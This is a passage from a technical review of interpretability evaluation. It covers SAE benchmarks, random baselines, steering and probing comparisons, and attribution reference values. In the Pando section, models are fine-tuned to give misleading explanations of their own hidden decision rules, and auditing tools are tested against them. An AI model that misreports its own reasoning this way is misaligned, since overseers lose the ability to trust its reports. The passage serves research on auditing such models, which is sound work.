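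The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions on average, each with a random strength. The four SAE designs were BatchTopK, JumpReLU, TopK and Matryoshka, which arranges its latents in nested levels. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 firing at once, matching the number of true features and the average number active. To measure recovery, the researchers found the decoder direction closest to each true feature by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones).

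When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so a lack of information doesn't explain the other three failures.

In the more realistic setting, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

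These percentages give equal weight to a feature that fires once in 300,000 samples and one that fires once in 20. One can calculate from the probabilities Korznikov and colleagues used that the most frequent 8% of features account for more than half of all firings, and the rarest 57% for less than 2%. Missing the rare features barely worsens reconstruction, though a researcher may need one of them. Rarity cannot explain the failures in the equal-frequency setting, where no feature was rare.

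An SAE can reconstruct well without learning the true features because it has so many directions to choose from. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come fairly close to almost any activation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder mostly learns to pick useful combinations, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

Their features fired independently, unlike those of a real network, so they repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again recovered features best. With 20 latents firing, its explained variance was 0.90 and the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64, compared with 0.80 and 0.32 for BatchTopK. At that sparsity, the four designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by recovery. Comparing explained variance between SAEs may therefore be informative, even though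 a value of 0.8 is weak evidence of how many features any one of them has found.

### Autoencoders with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained each baseline on the same activations as the ordinary SAE but restricted what it could learn:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent has a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
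- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting point must stay at or above 0.8. The encoder is free to learn.
- **Frozen encoder:** a random projection determines which inputs favour each latent. Training sets only the firing threshold and the decoder.

They trained these versions on 500 million tokens, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. In their main comparison, the baselines scored close to the ordinary SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72).

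No single baseline achieved all of these figures. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 latents firing, are more mixed.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
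| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder matches the ordinary SAE on editing but scores 6 points lower on single-latent probing. The frozen decoder is closer to the SAE on probing but scores 17 points lower on editing. Its random directions also depend partly on the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which worked better for this baseline than drawing them uniformly.

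Across both models and two SAE designs, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in one-sided tests in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training seeds, so the tests may have missed real differences in the remaining comparisons. The random baselines are therefore better described as "competitive" with the ordinary SAE than as having "matched" it.

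The editing results at layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama are hard to interpret for another reason. The ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 there, and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. The baselines may have scored close to the ordinary SAEs in these layers only because none of the SAEs could edit much.

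### How much the baselines could learn

A null baseline should lack the thing claimed, and the soft-frozen decoder does not clearly lack it. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. At that limit the new direction d is

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to r. Training is free to choose u. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. If training points u at the feature, d reaches a cosine of about 0.6 with it, nearly thirty times the typical value for unrelated directions.

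Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to represent arbitrary features. They calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of its 73,728 starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a particular feature. That rules out an exact match but not a partial match with a similarity of 0.6, which could be enough for a latent to have much the same effect as the feature.

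The scores suggest that training used this freedom. With uniformly drawn starting directions, explained variance was 0.430 for the fully frozen decoder, 0.785 for the soft-frozen one and 0.852 for the ordinary SAE. Letting the directions turn by up to 37 degrees thus closed 84% of the gap between the fully frozen decoder and the ordinary SAE. The editing score rose from 0.562 to 0.728, which closed the whole gap on that measure. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, or about 18 degrees, explained variance fell to 0.691 and editing to 0.681, both still well above the fully frozen decoder's scores.

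Another proposed explanation, called lazy training, is that an ordinary SAE may get most of its performance from small adjustments to random directions. In one training run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, compared with a final 0.86, while most directions were still close to where they started. This is good evidence that reconstruction does not require large movements, but weaker evidence that the small movements are meaningless, since a direction that moves only partway towards a feature can still carry a lot of information.

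The fully frozen decoder is a stricter baseline for claims about directions, but its encoder still learns when each latent should fire, and the interpretability and probing scores both measure firing. The frozen encoder is a better baseline for those scores, and it did noticeably worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90. The frozen encoder's probing accuracy was 0.638, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance, as some voxels did in the salmon.

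These results are strongest as evidence against the scores. The results on real activations do not show that the ordinary SAE failed to find features, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs. The artificial data provide more direct evidence against three of the designs, because the true features in those data were known. TopK succeeded on the artificial data but was hardly better than its frozen versions on real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues infer that its earlier success was an artefact of the artificial setting. That inference holds only if the benchmarks can detect better feature recovery, and their other results give reason to doubt that they can.

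### Damaged autoencoders as a test of the benchmarks

One way to find out what a benchmark measures is to break an SAE in a known way and see whether the score falls. Chanin (2026) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, using a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and the six quality measures in SAEBench, the standard suite.

One damaged copy of the autoencoder had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so every latent fired exactly as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The other copy had random weights and a single threshold, tuned so that about as many latents fired as in the original (124.5 on average, against 124.7).

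The suite also includes sae-probes, which is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and two tests based on ablation. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained to detect, for example, profession, using data where profession and gender always coincide. It then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much this corrects the probe. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks that probes for other professions degrade less.

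| Benchmark | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

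As expected, shuffling the decoder had no detectable effect on either kind of probing or on automated interpretability, since all three use the latents' values and ignore their directions. This doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants latents to detect concepts. But someone who plans to change a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations cannot rely on these scores, because they would be just as high if every direction belonged to the wrong latent. This insensitivity to direction also helps explain why Korznikov's frozen decoder scored so well.

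The other three scores fell for both damaged copies. For RAVEL, the drop was far larger than the variation between repeated runs. But the shuffled decoder is easy to detect, because shuffling ruins the reconstruction as well as the meaning of each latent. For targeted probe perturbation, Chanin counts the drop as a detection, but the original's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so this evidence is weak.

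A benchmark can detect damage and still be invalid. Chanin built an ideal SAE for artificial data, using the data's true directions and firing pattern, and compared it with 35 trained SAEs. At its standard setting, the spurious correlation removal benchmark ranked 11 of the 35 above the ideal SAE. At the same setting, scores on targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well the SAEs matched the true directions. He recommends that researchers stop using both benchmarks.

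The original SAE's probing score of 0.858 is about 36 percentage points above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The random copy scored 0.744, so random weights account for about 24 of those points, and the trained SAE's advantage is only about 11. Without this baseline, a researcher whose new SAE scored 0.75 might consider it weak but meaningful. The baseline score also seems fairly stable between studies, since Korznikov's frozen encoder scored 0.731 with five latents on a different SAE and a different set of tasks.

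Confirming a small gap above the random baseline takes more than one run. Chanin estimates from the variation between runs that two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 0.035 on single-latent sparse probing for the difference to be reliable. The gap in Korznikov's headline comparison is 0.03, so a single run of each would not have shown whether the SAEs differed. For sae-probes with one latent, the threshold is only 0.004.

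Probing scores are still some guide to an SAE's quality. On Chanin's artificial data, they had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how well the SAEs matched the true directions, for tasks that involved features the SAEs were large enough to learn. But the scores distinguished poorly between SAEs near the top of the scale. With 16 latents and tasks about single features, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, although the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

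## Simpler and black-box methods as rivals

Chanin's trained SAE beat its randomly weighted copy on sparse probing, so training the SAE had helped. A researcher who wants to detect a concept should also compare the SAE with a linear probe trained on the activations, which takes much less compute. If the probe scores higher, she has no reason to use the SAE to detect that concept, even if the SAE far outperforms its random copy.

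A comparison with a rival method is fair only if both methods get the same task, data and tuning budget.

White-box rivals use the network's activations or weights, but in a simpler way than the method under test. Linear probes are one example. Another is the difference in means, which takes the average activation on texts with a concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

w = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent)

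The dot product of w with a new activation h measures how strongly the concept is present. Steering adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes, which pushes its text towards the concept.

Black-box rivals use only the model's inputs and outputs. They include a prompt that asks the model for the concept, a count of the words in a text, and an agent that reads transcripts of the model's behaviour. If a black-box rival does as well as the method under test, the experiment gives no evidence that looking inside the network helped. When a white-box rival does better, the activations may still contain useful information that the method under test extracts badly.

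### Steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on both tasks. It used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written descriptions of SAE latents.

For detection, a language model wrote texts that expressed each concept. The supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples, and the test included hard cases, such as texts that used an ambiguous word in the wrong sense. The score was the area under the ROC curve.

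For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A judge model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

This score is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores zero. Wu and colleagues used ten instructions per concept, five to choose the steering strength and five to score the result. The table gives averages over the four layers for selected methods.

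| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word count | 0.914 | – |

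Most of the SAE's shortfall in detection came from the choice of latent. The published descriptions are sometimes wrong or shallow, and a misdescribed latent fails a test built on its description. The supervised methods avoided this problem because they learned from labelled examples of the concept. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to pick the latent, the gap between the SAE and the difference in means shrank by about nine-tenths.

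But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without any access to the network. Wu and colleagues say it relies on statistical biases in machine-written text. The best white-box method beat it by only 0.028, so even a score of 0.94 on this test is weak evidence that a method has found information in the activations beyond what the text alone provides.

Better detection did not lead to better steering. The latents chosen with labelled examples steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, and the linear probe, which was among the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE. A direction that separates two sets of texts may have little effect when added to the activations.

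Prompting did best in the steering test by a wide margin, but the task suits it because these models were trained to follow instructions. For someone who just wants Gemma to mention baseball, a prompt is the right baseline. But researchers also propose steering for situations where prompts are unreliable, such as when a user has found a way around them, and a test that uses ordinary instructions doesn't cover those situations.

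### Choosing better latents

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, others mainly change the output, and few do both. To find latents that change the output, Arad and colleagues project each latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary (a technique called the logit lens) and list the 20 tokens it favours most. They then amplify the latent while the model continues a neutral phrase ("In my experience,") and record how likely the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes. They drop latents with low scores.

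Their results on Gemma-2-9B, using AxBench's concepts, were:

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. At layer 31, though, the SAE's score nearly tripled when they reran it without any filter, and the filter then added only 0.083. They suggest the rerun differed because they drew different instructions or because the judge model is unstable. Either could also have changed the rivals' scores, which they took from AxBench without rerunning them. The filter also removes concepts whose latents steer badly, whereas the rivals' averages cover every concept. A stricter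 comparison would rerun ReFT-r1 and score it only on the concepts that passed the filter.

The filter does seem to pick out useful latents. A separate test counted how often the steered text contained the tokens a latent promotes. Dropping low-scoring latents raised the average from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while dropping the same number at random made no significant difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that people had given their own posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They labeled a latent "baseball" if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. On several of the sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The LoRA score again came from the earlier study, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's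 descriptions, which suggests that the tags were easier for any method.

Prompting remained ahead overall, but Jørgensen and Hansen found that steering had mostly closed the gap on the rating for including the concept. This is good evidence that the labels were right, because the latents produced text about the topics the labels named. Steered text lost points on other ratings, and Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage to the model.

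The two studies disagree about how to choose latents. Jørgensen and Hansen got most of their improvement by matching a latent's activity to labels, and adding Arad's output test helped only modestly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) agrees more with Arad and colleagues, because it found across several tasks that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering it. The two studies narrow AxBench's conclusion about SAEs, since badly chosen latents explain much of the poor steering, but neither overturns its result for prompting.

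### Sparse probing against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that ought to favour SAEs. If latents represent recognisable concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less training data and be more robust than one that uses thousands of raw activations. The team collected 113 classification datasets and varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the balance between classes and the share of wrong labels. They also tested whether probes still worked when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

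For each dataset, the SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the classes. Its rivals were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. In most of the tests Kantamneni and colleagues did not simply compare the best SAE probe with the best rival. They asked how much a practitioner who already had the rivals would gain from having SAE probes as well, a design they call the "quiver of arrows":

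gain = test score of the best method in (rivals + SAE probes) − test score of the best method in (rivals)

"Best" here means best on separate validation data. If the researcher chose by test score instead, adding a method could never lower the result and would sometimes raise it by luck. When the choice is made on validation data, adding a method can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on the test. The researcher picks the SAE probe, and the test score is 0.02 lower than with logistic regression.

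This is roughly what happened. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but average performance did not improve meaningfully. In the tests with wrong labels, where the validation data were also corrupted, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage for the SAE probe.

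SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the kind of text changed. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, and it did not fire on the French phrase. Its label would have looked correct to anyone who checked it only on English text.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They trained detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of this result. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

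Kantamneni and colleagues warn against concluding too much from such failures. A list of a model's true features might help a probe only slightly, because an ordinary probe can already find a useful direction without it. They also cite an exception, an earlier experiment in which, when labelled data were scarce, ablating SAE latents beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns).

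### How unequal tuning creates an advantage

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why their own results differed. In their main experiments, every probe used only the last token of a text. The Anthropic researchers had used all the tokens, taking each latent's highest value across the text for the SAE probes and each raw activation coordinate's highest value for the baseline.

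Taking the highest value across the text for both latents and activations was unfair to the baseline. If a latent for "France" fires anywhere in a text, the text probably mentions France, so the latent's highest value is informative. A single coordinate of the activations usually has no such meaning, and its highest value may come from a token unrelated to the question.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the baseline a better way to combine tokens. Their attention probe learns two vectors, q and v. For each token's activation x, the product x·q determines how much weight the token gets, and x·v is the token's vote:

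prediction = Σ softmax(x·q) × (x·v)

where softmax turns the products into positive weights that sum to 1. Using only last tokens, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Letting SAE probes use every token, while the baselines still used only the last, raised this to 19.6%. When both sides could choose between the last token and a pooling method suited to them, it fell to 8.7%.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes this as a pattern. Promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers worked hard enough on a baseline, even though they wanted the SAEs to do better.

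### Models that do not explain themselves

Black-box methods are hard to beat when asking the model is enough to get the information we want. Suppose an agent uses an interpretability tool to work out a model's hidden rule. If the model would have stated the rule when asked, the agent's success is no evidence that the tool helped. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark that controls for it.

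The experiment used 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each fine-tuned to follow its own hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Every input has ten fields (brand, price, miles per gallon and so on), and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to explain them confidently with a false rule that used other fields, and a third learned no explanations.

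An agent then saw a model's answers to ten inputs and had to predict the model's answers to 90 more. Some agents also received one tool's output for the same ten inputs. One language model wrote a rule based on this material, and another applied it. These two language models and their prompts stayed the same for every tool.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the observed answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the model's answer to a new input X. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

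0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows the rest. If a truthful explanation already settles the answer, I is zero and no tool can improve on it. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions, with 90% confidence intervals of about 2 points either way.

| Agent receives | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
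|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Examples and SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Decision-tree vote (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

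Asking the model for an explanation worked best when its explanations were truthful, but was slightly worse than giving the agents only the examples when it had learned to give misleading ones. Among the other tools, only the two gradient-based ones helped. Both measure how much each part of the input affects the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no", and one of them, RelP, uses a modified backward pass. RelP's lead over the examples alone grew to about 10 points when the agents had three examples instead of ten and no truthful explanation.

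The decision-tree vote, which Zhong and colleagues included for calibration, complicates this result. It generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. With misleading models it came within 0.2 points of RelP, even though it uses no information from inside the network. The theorem concerns a perfect predictor, but a real agent may use the examples poorly and gain from a tool for that reason alone. This may explain part of RelP's lead over the examples-only agent. The vote does have an unusual advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree, which an auditor would not normally know.

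RelP has a clearer advantage in identifying which fields the rule uses. In models without explanations, it scored 78.4 on a measure that penalizes both missed fields and false alarms, compared with 68.0 for the vote and 61.6 for the agent with examples only. An agent that names the right fields can still predict poorly, because it must also find the right thresholds, such as the price above which the model outputs no.

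To see why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues used each tool to score each field's importance, then measured what the scores depended on. After controlling for the field's identity and value, whether the field belonged to the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the plain gradient's, but at most 2.3% for the other tools they analysed. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

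The SAEs may have been at a particular disadvantage because they came from a public collection and were trained before Zhong and colleagues planted the rules, so they may have lacked latents for what the fine-tuning added. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation for the general pattern. An automated research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants, including several that used SAE latents, and its best variant was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP.

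### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Some newer tools describe a model's activations in text, but the descriptions may contain nothing a reader couldn't have learned from the prompt. Li and colleagues (2025) address this in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, using a baseline that has no access to the target model's activations. Information is privileged here if it is available from the activations but not from the text the model read and wrote.

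Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, made a similar comparison on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and has a model look for anything unexpected. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

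The proposed explanation for one of Gemma's coding errors was that a function's parameter names had misled the model. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the explanation as established, because a language model wrote it and it may be incomplete. They use only the measured result of each edit.

These results became a test for interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tools were an SAE, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) and a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words). In earlier exercises, all three had helped auditors investigate models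 fine-tuned to have hidden traits.

None of the tools improved predictions overall compared with the transcript alone. This held for two target models, three families of predictor and several attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better. Tools did help in some cases. For the coding error, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the parameter names. In other cases the output missed the relevant fact or misled the predictor, which cancelled the gains.

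Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually described both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other. This fits Pando's results, where tools that reported what was present in the network also failed, while gradients, which measure influence on the output, succeeded. CHIVE's three tools all read activations, so its negative result does not extend to gradient methods.

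The test is also limited, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, because its correct answers come from sampling the model. Anyone able to sample the model could run the edited prompt and would not need a tool. The transcript-only predictor was not allowed to do this, so it had no direct access to the answers. But the method restricts the test to questions that black-box experiments can settle. Anthropic mostly uses these tools where no such check exists, for instance to ask whether a model believed it had permission to do something. Most of the behaviours in the test were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviour may be easier to recognise in activations.

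### Discovery judged as classification

Supporters of SAEs value them partly because they need no labels and so can find things nobody was looking for. A classification test doesn't measure this ability, because the researcher supplies the concept.

Kantamneni and colleagues made two such discoveries. In a dataset that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, an SAE latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text didn't match many of the labels, and on inspection those labels were often wrong. The researchers then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. In another dataset, meant to distinguish human from machine-written text, the best latent fired mainly on punctuation. The machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, so a probe could score well by detecting only that.

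Logistic regression could reproduce both findings. It flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences, and when the researchers ran the human-or-machine classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But in both cases the researchers already knew what to look for, because they had found the problem with the SAE first. The SAE was therefore not necessary for the discovery, but someone with only logistic regression might not have thought to look. A direct test would give two groups of analysts the same flawed datasets and the same amount of time, give one group SAEs and the other ordinary probes, and count the flaws each group found.

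The grammar example also shows how an overall score can hide a difference. Measured against the corrected labels, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate. The latent did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences, so it must have done worse on the rest. That difference matters for auditing a dataset for errors, whereas someone building a grammar checker would care about overall accuracy.

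Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose that interpretability methods should have to beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning on practical tasks, though they also defend exploratory work that has no immediate use. Exploratory findings can also be compared with what someone could learn from reading the transcript alone. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, include case studies that use activation-reading tools, but Karvonen and colleagues note that most of them lack this comparison. They suggest that future investigations state which information was visible in the transcript and which came only from the tool.

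## Reference values and control directions in attribution, ablation and steering

The most useful tools in Pando measured how strongly each part of an input influenced the model's output. Any measure of influence needs a point of comparison, because a word matters only if the output would have been different with something else in its place. Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) that "important" features make sense only relative to a replacement, although researchers often present them without mentioning one. The choice of replacement is therefore an assumption that a researcher can vary.

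### Reference inputs

Integrated gradients, one of the saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, makes the replacement explicit. For a real input x and a reference input x′, it gives feature j the credit

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope of the output f with respect to feature j along the straight line from the reference x′ to the real input x. The credits for all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

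An invented model takes a two-pixel image, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and computes f = 3x₁ + x₂. The image is x = (0.2, 0.9). The slopes are constant, 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the integral is easy to compute.

| Reference | Credit to pixel 1 | Credit to pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 1.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 3 × (−0.8) = −2.4 | 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1 | −2.5 |

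Pixel 2 matters more than pixel 1 when the reference is black, but pixel 1 matters far more when it is white. Both rows are correct, since the first explains why the output is 1.5 higher than for a black image and the second explains why it is 2.5 lower than for a white one. A black reference also assigns zero attribution to every black pixel, because x_j − x′_j is then zero, which is a problem if the object in the picture is black.

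### The deletion metric

Researchers who want to know which attribution method is best face the same choice again, because the usual tests also replace parts of the input. The deletion metric works like Binder and colleagues' blurring test, but with any fill-in value. The researcher replaces the top-ranked pixel, records the classifier's score for the class in question, replaces the next pixel as well, and continues until only fill-in remains. The result is

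deletion = Σᵢ f(x with its i top-ranked pixels replaced)

A low total means the score fell quickly, which counts in the attribution method's favour. The insertion metric starts from an image made entirely of fill-in and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a high total is better.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods, using the ResNet50 classifier and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried 11 ways to fill in the deleted pixels, including black, the dataset's average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill-in, and was just as unstable for a second classifier with a different architecture. A researcher could therefore look for a fill-in that favoured a particular method.

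This can happen in the two-pixel model, where ranking by the plain gradient (3 against 1) deletes pixel 1 first, but ranking by gradient times input (0.6 against 0.9) deletes pixel 2 first.

| Fill-in | Pixel 1 first | Pixel 2 first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the pixel black | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | Gradient times input |
| Darken the pixel by 0.1 | 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3 | 1.4 + 1.1 = 2.5 | Plain gradient |

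Turning a pixel black lowers the output by the pixel's weight times its value. Darkening it by a fixed amount lowers the output in proportion to the weight, regardless of the pixel's value.

Picard and colleagues offer a proof for linear models in general. When the fill-in is zero, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients both produce the best possible order, as do two methods that mask parts of the image. When deletion instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, they conclude that the plain gradient is optimal, but the proof appears to contain a sign error. Such noise is positive on average, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and reversing the gradient's order gives the lowest total. The broader point still holds, because the best order changes with the fill-in.

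Insertion rankings were much more stable for ResNet50, but their stability is not a reason to trust them. About 80% of the insertion score built up while the images were still far from anything in the classifier's training data, so a method could score well by restoring whichever pixels made the image resemble that data soonest. Deletion scores came mostly from images closer to normal.

A good fill-in for a deleted part of an image would remove information without making the image look strange. None of the usual fill-ins did both, and those that removed more information produced stranger images. Some were not neutral inputs either, since ResNet50 still predicted a class with confidence in most cases when given an image of nothing but fill-in. A generative model can fill the gap realistically, but it may restore the information that was removed. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies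 by the snow behind them, the generator will replace the deleted snow with more snow.

Picard and colleagues instead optimised an image until the classifier's activations just before the final layer were close to zero, and used it as the fill-in. It removed more information than the usual fill-ins for a given degree of strangeness. But each classifier needs its own fill-in, which makes deletion scores harder to compare between classifiers.

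### Unnatural inputs

Critics of deletion tests usually object that the score may fall because the altered input is strange, rather than because information is missing. Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak, because if a researcher replaces a word and a particular model's confidence drops, the replacement unambiguously caused the drop.

Their own objection concerns what readers expect to learn from an explanation. Suppose a model learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and a researcher then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder token that never occurred in training. Each measurement compares the model's output for the word with its output for the placeholder. The placeholder output depends largely on the model's random starting weights and training settings, so the explanation partly reflects these, although a reader may expect it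 to reflect what the model learned about words.

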